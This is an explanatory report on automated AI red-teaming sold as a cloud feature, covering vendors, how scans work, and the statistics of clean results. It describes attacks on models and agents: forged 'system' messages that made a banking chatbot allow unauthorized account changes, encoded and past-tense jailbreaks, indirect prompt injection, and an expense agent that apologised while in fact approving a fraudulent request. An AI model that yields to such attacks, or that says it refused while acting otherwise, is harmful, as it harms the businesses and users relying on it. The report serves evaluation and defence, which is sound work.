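# Push-Button AI Red-Teaming: What Changes When Adversarial Testing Becomes a Cloud Feature

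## What is AI red-teaming, and what does it mean to turn it into a cloud feature?

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an artificial intelligence system to find harmful or insecure behaviour before others do. The target can be a bare language model, an application built around one, such as a bank's chatbot, or an AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to take actions such as issuing refunds. A red-teamer might try to get hateful text from the model, another customer's records from the chatbot, or a refund above the permitted limit from the agent. Specialists used to do this work by hand. Since 2025, cloud platforms and security companies have sold it as an automated scan that any developer with an account can start. Software generates the attacks, scores the results and summarises them in a report.

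The name comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop simulation with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours from that game to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency adopted the idea in the 1980s and had independent evaluators probe classified computer systems as an attacker would. By the 1990s organizations were hiring "tiger teams" to do much the same.

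The military also kept a broader version of red-teaming. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, instructors at Fort Leavenworth taught US officers to challenge assumptions and argue the contrary case within their own planning staffs. Majumdar and colleagues regard this team exercise in critical thinking as the core of red-teaming. It can begin before anyone has built anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They argue that the AI field has kept the attacks and dropped most of the critical thinking. Even if that overstates the change, the distinction matters for a product, because companies can package attacks but nobody sells a challenge to a project's premises.

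AI red-teaming came to public attention after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, had tried to make the largest language models misbehave, and President Biden had signed an executive order, since rescinded, that called on developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) define the practice as methodically probing a system as an adversary would, and observe that with generative AI it increasingly means provoking a model into responses its makers do not want. They also find the term fuzzy, with no settled line between red-teaming and evaluation or penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break into software).

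Three more terms recur throughout this report. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the guide to an open-source Amazon toolkit for building agents, defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get a model to do something its instructions forbid. Prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a developer gave the model. An attacker may type it in directly or, in the indirect form that Microsoft (2025) describes, hide it in an email, a document or the output of a tool, which an agent then reads while working on a legitimate user's task. A guardrail is a filter or rule around a model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

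### How an expert engagement runs

An expert test is red-teaming that specialists plan and lead, whatever tools they use. They start by learning what the target system is for, what data it can reach, which tools it can call, what software surrounds it, and who will depend on it. Much of this is undocumented, so the team has to ask the people who built the system or find out by probing it.

Next the team decides what kind of attacker to imitate, as security teams often do. The choice shapes the rest of the exercise, since a fraudster with an account at the bank has different means from a dishonest employee. The team must also decide which harms matter, which is harder for AI than for computer security because there is seldom an agreed list. Gillespie and colleagues recount that early red teams had to write their own taxonomies of harm while designers were still wondering what to probe for.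 OpenAI started with a hypothesis about which areas were riskiest, tested those, and adjusted as it went. Before releasing GPT-4, it sought help from more than 50 experts, most of them from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that polices abuse on online platforms.

The testers then attack the system. In *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, Daniels and Muneer (2026) describe how consultants from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, tested a banking chatbot before its launch. The team quickly found an exposed interface to the bank's server that let them insert database commands (an SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws in web software) and take control of the database server. They also noticed that the application sent the chat history back to the server in a form the user could edit, so they added fake "system" messages, the kind a model treats as coming from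 its developers. The model treated the forged history as real, disregarded its primary instructions and let the team make unauthorized changes to accounts.

Outsiders tend to overlook the interpretation step, in which someone has to work out whether a bad response would do harm in this setting, how far an attacker could take it, and what caused it. In the Mandiant case, the cause was that the application accepted whatever conversation history the user's side sent back without verifying it. Daniels and Muneer recommend adding a cryptographic signature to the history, and rewording the model's instructions would not have fixed the flaw.

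The engagement ends with a report and, if the client is serious about fixing the problems, a retest. Majumdar and colleagues describe tracking each issue, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and then verifying that the fix has not introduced a new problem. Without these steps, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

### From service to feature

Commoditizing a service means turning it from something made to order into a uniform product that buyers get ready-made. For AI red-teaming, this change has three parts.

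Turning red-teaming into a cloud feature lowers both its price and the skill it requires. When the scan launched, Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) described expert red-teaming as resource- and time-intensive work that can become a bottleneck for companies in a hurry to adopt AI. Running the scan took a few lines of Python, and Microsoft billed it by consumption. Seven months later, Microsoft added a wizard that requires no code.

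The test also becomes standardized. Every customer can run the same recommended attack techniques, which Microsoft sorts into easy, moderate and difficult, against the same stock categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that an automated judge counts as successful. A developer can compare this week's rate with last week's, which is hard to do with a consultant's prose report. Because the categories are the same for everyone, they don't cover one bank's rules for changing an account.

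Finally, the seller bundles the test with the platform that hosts the system. Microsoft's scan is part of Foundry, the service where its cloud customers build and run AI applications. The results are stored there, and a team can have the scan run automatically whenever it changes its software. This bundling may matter more than the price, because a company can run the scan without having to find specialists, sign a contract with them and give them access to its systems.

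Such a product takes over the middle stages of an expert engagement by generating and sending the attacks, scoring the responses and drafting the report. It takes over the earlier stages only in part. Strands Agents' *Reduced cost, better isolation, and more resilience* describes a generator in Amazon's toolkit that inspects an agent's tools and instructions and writes attacks to suit them. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* claims that the company's own engine automatically tailors its approach to the target. Microsoft's scan drafts a list of actions the agent must never take, or must not take without human approval, but Microsoft requires a person to confirm that list before the run because only the customer knows its own policies.

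The customer still has to decide which adversary to fear, whether a recorded breach matters, how to repair it and whether to launch anyway. The sellers describe the scan as one part of this larger job. The Strands Agents guide tells users to read the conversation that led to a breach, fix the cause and run the same cases again, and warns, "Don't read a clean run as proof of safety." AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advises customers who red-team their agents to set their own schedule and build their own library of scenarios, with automated tools to cover "common patterns". Microsoft reported at launch that the most effective strategies it had seen used tools to surface risks and expert teams to analyse them.

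### Who sells what

Microsoft opened the preview of its AI Red Teaming Agent on 4 April 2025. The tool packaged PyRIT, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft's own red team had written, and tested whether models and applications produced unsafe content. On 25 November 2025 Microsoft extended the preview to cover the testing of agents, with tests for leaks of sensitive data, prohibited actions, straying from the assigned task and indirect prompt injection.

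On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose open-source tool for testing AI applications was already widely used. It plans to make automated red-teaming a "native part" of Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. The deal gives a company that makes models ownership of a popular tool for testing them, though the open-source project continues.

Smaller specialists are being bought too. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists six commercial red-teaming platforms and gives dates for deals to buy three of them. The cloud security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025. Anaconda, which distributes software for data scientists, announced on 4 August 2026 that it was buying Enkrypt AI. The security company CrowdStrike signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode on 3 November 2026, but the deal had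 not closed six days later.

Amazon and Google are harder to place because both use the language of attacks to describe products that test quite different things. One way to tell these products apart is by what counts as a successful attack. A product tests ordinary software if success means breaking a login or stealing a database, and it tests AI if success means getting a model to produce output or take an action it should not.

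By that check, Amazon's best-known offering is a software test. AWS previewed its Security Agent in late 2025, and on 31 March AWS (2026) made it generally available as on-demand penetration testing, to replace what it called a "periodic bottleneck". In June, AWS (2026) made the service part of a larger product, Continuum. AI agents carry out the attacks, at $50 per task-hour, but the targets AWS lists are web applications and the interfaces programs use to communicate.

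Amazon offers AI red-teaming through its Strands toolkit. The red-teaming module appeared at the company's New York summit in 2026, according to *AWS Summit New York 2026*, a round-up by the consultancy Caylent. It launched with five categories of risk, and its guide now lists seven, from prompt injection to breaches of business rules. The module is free code that a programmer has to assemble, so it is not a push-button service. Customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, can also use Recon, an automated red-teaming tool that the security firm Protect AI connected to Bedrock in April 2025, according to its Business Wire announcement. More recently, Amazon has focused on controlling what agents do. At its annual conference in December 2026, it presented Greenlight, a guardrail that checks an agent's actions against fixed rules and blocks those that break them, according to ICTjournal's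 *AWS lance de nouveaux outils pour fiabiliser et sécuriser les agents IA* (2026). Guardrails are among the things a red team would attack.

Google sells AI red-teaming mainly as expert labour. Google Cloud lists "Red teaming for AI" among Mandiant's consulting services. Google's automated attacker, Red Agent, comes from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. It entered public preview in April 2026, as Wiz announced, and is now on general sale. Wiz says Red Agent probes custom-built software and interfaces for logic flaws and ways around their access controls, so it belongs in the same category as Amazon's penetration test. Techzine reported that the "virtual red team" in Google's Security Command Center looks for weaknesses in a customer's cloud set-up. Wiz's platform for protecting AI applications takes in findings about attacks on AI behaviour from outside partners, according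 to Security Boulevard's *Wiz Launches AI-APP to Tackle ‘New Anatomy’ of Cyber Risk* (2026).

The software tests are still relevant to AI. Mandiant got into the bank's database through an ordinary web flaw, the kind that Red Agent or Continuum is built to find. But a company could pass such a test and still not know whether a customer can talk its chatbot into giving a refund.

### Two expectations

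Microsoft hopes the cheap, bundled scan will make red-teaming "accessible" to teams that are new to AI safety. Red teams are expensive, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, and smaller companies may not be able to afford one. Without a scan, many of them would probably do no adversarial testing at all, so even a generic scan adds some scrutiny.

The opposite expectation is compliance theatre, or testing done for the record it produces, whatever it finds. Critics were already calling AI red-teaming "security theater" when people still did it by hand, and a product makes the record much easier to obtain. Microsoft launched its scan saying that trustworthy AI is "not a one-time checkbox", and later recommended the no-code wizard to non-technical staff for quick runs "for compliance and governance". A customer that has never tested its chatbot can use that wizard to find problems and fix them.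 Another can use it to file a clean report, one that records no successful attack or a rate below the customer's own threshold, and then stop using specialists.

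## What happens when someone presses the button?

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent is a convenient example to follow from start to finish because Microsoft documents each step of a scan and publishes a list of the product's weaknesses. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2025), a Microsoft speaker described the product as a hosted version of PyRIT, the toolkit Microsoft's red team uses, with a simpler programming interface and a dashboard.

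### From risk category to scorecard

The user first names a target and picks the risk categories to test. If the scan runs on the user's own computer, the target can be any application that takes in text and returns text, whichever company hosts it. Scans in Microsoft's cloud cover only models and agents on Microsoft's platform, according to the company's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*.

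The service then supplies attack goals from a set Microsoft curated for each category. The July 2025 version of Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* gives a default of ten goals for each of the four standard categories of harmful content, which the user can raise to 100. A user who keeps the default and selects no attack strategy sends the target 40 plain requests, which Microsoft calls the "most naive method". Models with ordinary safety training refuse many of these. Microsoft's *Task 01*, a workshop exercise for developers, has learners send 20 prompts, five per category, and confirm that every attack failed.

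Attack strategies make the requests harder to recognise. Microsoft lists 24 of them, and 18 change only how the text is written, for instance by converting it to Morse code or swapping letters for look-alikes. A model may still be able to read the disguised text when its safety training, or a filter in front of it, fails to recognise the request. Another strategy rewords the request as a question about the past. Jailbreak templates surround the request with extra text, which often gives the model a role to play. Two strategies spread the attack over several turns, and one of these, Crescendo, starts mildly and escalates. The list also includes indirect prompt injection.

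Microsoft grades the strategies by the effort they would require from an attacker, but the labels sound more impressive than the attacks. Re-encoding text is "easy", and rewording it with a second language model is "moderate". The "difficult" attack in the default set combines the two by rewording the request in the past tense and then encoding it.

Every chosen strategy applies to every attack goal, and the plain version goes out as well. With *c* categories, *g* goals in each category and *s* strategies, a single-turn scan therefore produces

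*c* × *g* × (1 + *s*)

pairs of attack and response. Four categories with one goal each and four strategies make 20 pairs. The default 40 goals, with all five strategies in Microsoft's standard groups, make 240. That sounds like a lot of testing, but there are still only 40 different harmful requests behind it.

The target answers, and a judge marks each attack as a success or a failure. The judge is a Microsoft service called Risk and Safety Evaluations, and Microsoft (2025) explained at launch that it charges customers for using this service. A sample row in the guide to local scans shows why the verdicts need interpretation. The attack, filed under violence, asked what a file contained on a violent subject. The target replied that it couldn't open files, and the judge detected a refusal and recorded a failed attack. But the target had no file to open, so its reply wasn't a refusal on safety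 grounds, and the row doesn't show what an application with access to the file would have done.

The scorecard turns these verdicts into an attack success rate and breaks it down by risk category, complexity and individual strategy. Because the scan sends only hostile messages, it doesn't penalize a target for being useless. The practice target in Microsoft's guide is a dummy that answers every message with the same polite refusal, and it would presumably score 0%, the best possible result.

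Other companies' scans have much the same parts. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes one that generates prompts, applies attack strategies and writes a report, but the customer has to provide the judge model.

### Who or what writes the attacks

Products differ more in where their attacks come from. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) describes three designs that the company sells in Prisma AIRS, its AI security product.

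The simplest method is a fixed attack library, a set of ready-made prompts that the company sorts under security, safety and compliance. Every target gets the same test, so a developer can compare two models, or one application before and after a fix. But known attacks become less effective as model makers train against them. F5 (2026), an application security company, responds by issuing new "signature" packs, much as antivirus companies do. Its May pack added more than 10,000 prompts, including a technique that hides a fake conversation in search results. These updates make results harder to compare, because a higher success rate after an update may reflect the new attacks rather than a change in the application. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, find example-based testing limited in both scale and validity, and propose measuring how many kinds of risk the attacks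 cover as well as how often they succeed.

A second design has a language model write the attacks and adapt them to the target's answers, so it can try another approach if the target refuses one. Palo Alto Networks calls this an Agent Scan, a confusing name because the agent is the attacker, while the target may be any AI system. The customer can give the attacker no knowledge, partial knowledge or full knowledge of how the target works.

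The choice of attack can greatly change the result. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, D'Angelo (2025), in *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*, tested it within minutes using Promptfoo, the tool his company makes. The baseline attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time. Jailbreak strategies raised the rate to 61.0% in a single turn and 78.5% over several turns. The model was the same throughout, though these figures don't isolate the effect of adaptation and D'Angelo had a product to sell. Because an adaptive attacker may take a different path on every run, a lower rate next week could mean that the target has improved, or it could be due to chance.

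The customer can also upload its own attack set, which is the obvious way to test a bank's rules for changing an account. The quality of the test then depends on the people who write the prompts. In the July 2025 version of Microsoft's local scan, the customer also has to label each prompt with one of the four content categories, because the judge scores nothing else. A bank could upload a request for an unauthorized transfer, but the judge would check the answer for violence, hatred, sexual content or encouragement of self-harm, and not for whether the system agreed to make the transfer.

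Microsoft's scan mostly uses a library of attacks and rewords them mechanically, adding an attacking model for some strategies. Palo Alto Networks reports a risk score from 0 to 100 instead of a simple success rate, so customers can't directly compare the two companies' headline numbers. Palo Alto Networks' library and agent reports also recommend security controls, according to its *AI Red Teaming*, and the company sells such controls.

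### When the target is an agent

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can fail through what it does as well as what it writes, and its reply may not match its actions. *Day 24｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰* (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology forum, demonstrates this with an expense-approval agent that the developer had deliberately made vulnerable. The developer used PyRIT to attack the agent with a message from someone claiming to stand in for the manager. The agent apologised and said it could not help with an unauthorized approval, but the system had already approved the expense. A judge that read only the apology would have marked the attack as a failure.

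Microsoft's judge therefore checks the agent's use of tools as well as its final answer. To keep the attacks away from real records, Microsoft gives the agent mock versions of cloud services, such as a database and a store of passwords, and fills them with synthetic data. The scan sends prompts requesting this data, either directly or under a pretext. The judge checks for text in the format of, say, a bank account number, and counts a match whether the number came from the mock database or the model made it up. This pattern matching could presumably miss a leak with no fixed format, such as a patient's diagnosis in plain prose.

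To test for prohibited actions, the scan generates attacks from descriptions of the agent's tools and a list of forbidden actions that the customer has confirmed. Microsoft's template for that list bans some actions outright, such as social scoring. It allows financial transactions if a person approves them, and permanent changes, such as deleting a file, if the agent also discloses what it is about to do. The judge can check the agent's actions against each of these rules.

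In tests for indirect prompt injection, a mock tool returns a planted instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. A separate test, task adherence, checks whether the agent reached the user's goal, obeyed its rules and followed the right procedure. This test mixes ordinary requests with hostile ones, so an agent may fail simply because it handled an ordinary request badly.

These tests run only in Microsoft's cloud and only on agents that Microsoft hosts. They support calls to Azure tools, but not function calls, which are the usual way to connect an agent to a company's own code. They also exclude agents that operate a web browser, control a computer or call other agents. An agent that issues refunds through the company's own payment code therefore seems to fall outside the tests, although its mistakes could cost the company money. Microsoft describes the tests for data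 leaks and prohibited actions as single-turn and English-only, but its sample code for the prohibited-actions test asks for five turns.

### The limits Microsoft states

Microsoft's documentation lists the scan's known limitations. The synthetic data doesn't represent a customer's real data. The mock tools can return that synthetic data but can't imitate how real tools behave, so the scan can't follow an attack through to its consequences. Microsoft also has no completely closed sandbox, meaning a sealed environment in which an agent can do no outside damage. It therefore limits the attacks to avoid real-world harm, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

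The judge is a generative model, and Microsoft describes its results as potentially "non-deterministic, non-predictive", so the same scan can give different rates on different days. Microsoft warns of false positives and recommends that people review the results before acting on them. But a reviewer who reads only the attacks recorded as successful will miss any harmful answers that the judge failed to flag. Cloud scans also make review harder because Microsoft removes the text of the attacks from the results, to spare developers and non-technical staff from reading disturbing material. The reviewer must then assess each answer without seeing the attack that produced it.

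In mid-2025 the scan covered four categories of harmful content in single-turn exchanges. It now covers ten categories, including copyrighted material and insecure code, and uses multi-turn attacks as well. *Foundry Control Plane* (slbird, 2025), a post on Microsoft's blog, called the agent generally available, Microsoft's term for features it supports in production, on 18 November 2025, a week before Microsoft announced the agent tests as a preview. By June 2026, a Microsoft status table listed red teaming as generally available, while guardrails for agents were still in preview. Microsoft's documentation still listed the limitations, including on the page for the older version of the platform.

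On 18 November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* placed the scan in a bundle called Foundry Safety, together with guardrails and a compliance dashboard. Microsoft says the guardrails enforce the safety controls, and evaluations and red-teaming "prove it holds". This is a strong claim, since Microsoft itself questions the predictive value of the results.

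The scanner has also had ordinary software bugs. Microsoft's *azure-ai-evaluation_1.16.0* (2026), a set of release notes from March, lists fixes for a risk category that the scan had silently skipped and for errors in the judging service that it had counted as successful attacks. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *azure-ai-evaluation_1.16.2* (2026) fixed a fault that made the scan always report a 0% attack success rate for hate and unfairness. In April, Microsoft's *azure-ai-evaluation_1.16.6* (2026) repaired multi-turn attacks that had been failing silently. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing these fixes, but three of the four faults could make a target look safer than it was, and a customer would have had trouble spotting them from the scorecard alone.

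### Reading one scorecard

*Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (Fox, August 2025) describes a scan of a sample shopping assistant for a fictional outdoor store. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a product database and adds the matching entries to the model's prompt. Such an application is worth scanning as a whole because adding retrieval can make a model less safe, as *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found by comparing eleven models with and without it.

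Fox ran the assistant on three small models, all now old. The attack success rate was 0% with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, 2% with Meta's llama3.1:8b and 12.5% with hermes3:3b, a model whose description calls it "neutrally-aligned". For the last of these, Fox published the counts behind the percentage:

| hermes3:3b | Attacks | Successes | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate and unfairness | 16 | 0 | 0% |
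| Self-harm | 16 | 5 | 31.25% |
| Sexual content | 12 | 1 | 8.33% |
| Violence | 12 | 1 | 8.33% |
| **All attacks** | **56** | **7** | **12.5%** |
| Of these, easy | 24 | 2 | 8.33% |
| Of these, moderate | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Of these, difficult | 16 | 3 | 18.75% |

Fox gives no counts for the other two models. If they faced the same 56 attacks, the 2% for llama3.1:8b would mean that one attack succeeded.

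With so few attacks, one success more or less moves the overall rate for hermes3:3b by 1.8 percentage points and the rate for violence by 8.3. At least one of the seven successes is debatable. Asked about making a weapon, the model recommended a navigation device from the store's catalogue, then added that it wasn't suitable. The judge counted this as a success because the model had tried to answer. The verdict is defensible because, as Fox observes, a store would not want its products mentioned in that context, but the answer would have embarrassed the store without helping anyone build a weapon. The 0% for hate and unfairness may also be unreliable, given the later bug. Microsoft's release notes don't give the date when that fault appeared, though, and it may well have come after Fox's scan.

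The total also depends on the mix of attacks. Fox built the difficult attacks from past-tense rewording and URL encoding because those two strategies had worked best in previous scans. The total for hermes3:3b would have been 8.33% with only the easy attacks and 18.75% with only the difficult ones.

The 0% for gpt-4o-mini reflects both the model and a content filter. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, filters both the prompts and the responses of the OpenAI models it hosts. The filter caught many of the attacks, and the assistant told the user that the message had been flagged. The attacks that got through, mostly disguised ones, reached a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to avoid toxic answers. The other two models ran without Azure's filter, through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Comparing gpt-4o-mini with hermes3:3b therefore doesn't separate the effect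 of the model from that of the filter, which would have required scanning both models with and without it. Fox expected gpt-4o-mini to score 0% without the filter too, but did not test this.

A store deciding whether to launch the assistant may not need to know how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the filter, since attackers would face both together. It would need to know if it planned to loosen the filter, move the model to another host, or choose a model based on its score. Fox advised anyone who wanted to use a model like hermes3:3b in production to add Azure's filter and scan again, hoping for an attack success rate near 0%. Adding the filter would not change the model, which had failed the first scan.

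## What does a clean report prove?

Suppose a company runs Microsoft's local scan on its default settings, without any attack strategies. The scan sends 40 attack goals, ten in each of four categories of harmful content, and the judge records no successes. On the sample scorecard in Microsoft's guide, this result appears as a column of 0.00s. The application may still fail fairly often, as a simple probability calculation shows.

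### Forty goals and no failures

Treat the 40 goals as independent draws from a large pool of similar requests, and assume for the moment that the judge makes no mistakes. If the application fails on a share *p* of that pool, its chance of getting through *n* goals without a single failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For an application that fails 1% of the time, this comes to 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. Two out of three such applications would pass clean.

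The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 7.2%. An application with a failure rate above 7.2% would fail at least once in more than 95 of every 100 such scans, so the company can rule out those higher rates with 95% confidence. It can't rule out 5% or 2%. It also can't conclude that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.2%, because that depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the scan.

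The bound for any one category is much weaker, since each is tested with only ten goals. No failures in ten goals rules out only failure rates above 26%. A counselling service that ran the scan mainly to check for encouragement of self-harm would have learned very little.

The table applies the formula to other failure rates. The last column shows how many goals a scan needs for an application with that failure rate to have less than a 5% chance of getting a clean report.

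| True failure rate | Chance of passing 40 goals clean | Goals needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 13% | 59 |
| 1% | 67% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 29,956 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this kind of mistaken pass "false certification" and derives the same minimums of 299 and 2,995 prompts. Of the eight public test suites Kaur examined, seven have enough prompts for the 1% standard and none has enough for 0.1%. A customer who raises Microsoft's local scan to its maximum of 100 goals per content category tests 400 in total, which is enough for the 1% standard overall. Within a single category, though, an application that fails 1% of the time would still have a 37% chance of showing no failures. The guide offers more goals in a few other categories, but only insecure code, with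 389, has more than 299.

### How far a clean result should move a buyer

A buyer usually has to choose between two views of an application, that it is good enough or that it isn't. Kaur compares an elevated failure rate, *p*ᵤ, with an acceptable one, *p*ₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the worse application divided by the chance of getting it from the better one:

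Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the better application. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, the ratio for 40 goals is 0.82. A buyer who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of the worse one at 45%, down from 50%. With rates of 10% and 5% instead, the ratio is 0.12 and the chance of the worse one falls to 10%. A clean scan that is good evidence about common failures is therefore very weak evidence about uncommon ones.

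How small the ratio needs to be depends on the stakes. Kaur's example is a regulator that starts from even odds and considers an unsafe launch 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 trials when telling 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 when telling 0.1% from 0.05%.

Testing for very rare harms can take an impractical number of trials. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of the worse hypothesis if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and look for other evidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one possible source. Ordinary sampling of a well-trained model seldom turns up a harmful output, so it typically gives a lower bound of zero on the chance of one. The paper's method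 steers the model's choice of words towards harm and derives a tighter lower bound that is still rigorous. It can show that a rare danger exists, but it would presumably need more access to the model than customers of a hosted service have.

### Why 240 attacks are not 240 tests

Microsoft's standard strategies turn 40 goals into 240 attacks, but the six versions of each goal may not be independent. A model that recognises a request for bomb-making instructions may refuse all six, whether they are in plain English, Morse code or the past tense. A clean result would lower the upper bound from 7.2% to 1.2% only if all 240 attacks were independent.

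Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of related prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. The result is the effective sample size. For 40 groups of six, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 160 independent prompts, and 0.5 leaves 69. If the versions in each group always succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 40, the number of original prompts. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends calculating the bound itself with a statistical model of the groups.

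The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to take it from an earlier run that produced some failures, or assume a pessimistic value. The 40 goals may also be related, if several of the ten on violence paraphrase one another.

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 to show how easy it is to count the wrong thing. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That supports an estimate of the rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated because Anthropic didn't publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

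Counting trials is even harder when attackers adapt to the target's answers. Each message depends on what came before, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages. A second trial requires starting over with a different operator or random seed.

These bounds also apply only to the pool the goals came from. Kaur compared two popular sets of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary conversations, so this doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

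A clean report also can't rule out new attacks, even when the setting stays the same. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent running on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back for testing. Repeating the old attacks thousands of times would have measured the 11% rate more precisely without revealing this weakness.

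### Positive controls

A clean result can mean that the application resisted the attacks, or that the scan could not have found the flaw. Laboratories distinguish between these explanations with a positive control, a sample known to contain what the test should detect. For a scan, the control is a system known to have the weakness the scan is looking for. If the scan finds nothing there either, its clean report on the real application is no evidence that the application lacks that weakness.

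Such a check would have exposed the fault that made Microsoft's scanner report a 0% success rate for hate and unfairness no matter how the target responded. A developer could easily write a dummy target that always returns the same harmful answer. This would test the judge and the software around it, but not the attacks. The practice target in Microsoft's guide can't serve as a control because it refuses everything.

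Testing the attacks requires a real model with weak defences. Fox's scans of the shopping assistant on Microsoft's blog included one, hermes3:3b, more or less by accident. Attacks succeeded when the application ran on that model, which makes the clean result for gpt-4o-mini more meaningful. But none of the successful attacks involved hate or unfairness, so they don't show that the scan could detect failures of that kind.

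In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against models from four companies and counted those that worked on at least 75% of the dangerous requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. They found 63 against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some of the jailbreaks worked against Grok and Gemini, the two zeros can't be explained by feeble attacks. Even so, the researchers warn that meeting their standard "does not guarantee a secure model".

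Kaur expresses the value of a control in two numbers. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a testing procedure breaks an unacceptable system, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of *n* clean runs is then

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Suppose the procedure has a 90% chance of finding a failure in a bad system (*q*₁) and a 10% chance of finding one in a good system (*q*₀). A clean run is then one ninth as likely from a bad system as from a good one. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to give equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. If *q*₁ and *q*₀ are both 90%, the ratio is 1 and a clean run is no evidence, because the procedure finds failures in good and bad systems equally often. These figures are illustrative, and *q*₀ is hard to measure in practice because the tester first needs a system that everyone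 accepts as safe enough.

A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is good. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that one red-teaming agent had an 85% success rate against Meta's Llama Scout over 68 attack goals. The attacks evidently produced answers that the judge counted as failures. A buyer would also need the tool's success rate against a well-defended model to know how much a clean result from it would prove.

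A scan can report a high attack success rate because it counts acceptable behaviour as failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 "harmful" prompts that other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or for an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts on political activities, the reviewers found that one clearly called for a breach of OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A safe model might well answer many of these prompts, and a scan that used them would record each answer as a successful attack.

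### When the judge is wrong

So far the judge has been perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the attack success rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true share of attacks that succeed. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

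Suppose that 1% of attacks succeed, and that the judge correctly flags 80% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures. The report will show a success rate of 0.8% + 4.95% = 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate, and about six in seven of the recorded successes will be false. If the developer then blocks half of the attacks that really succeed, the reported rate will fall only to about 5.4%, a change that nobody could distinguish from chance in a small scan.

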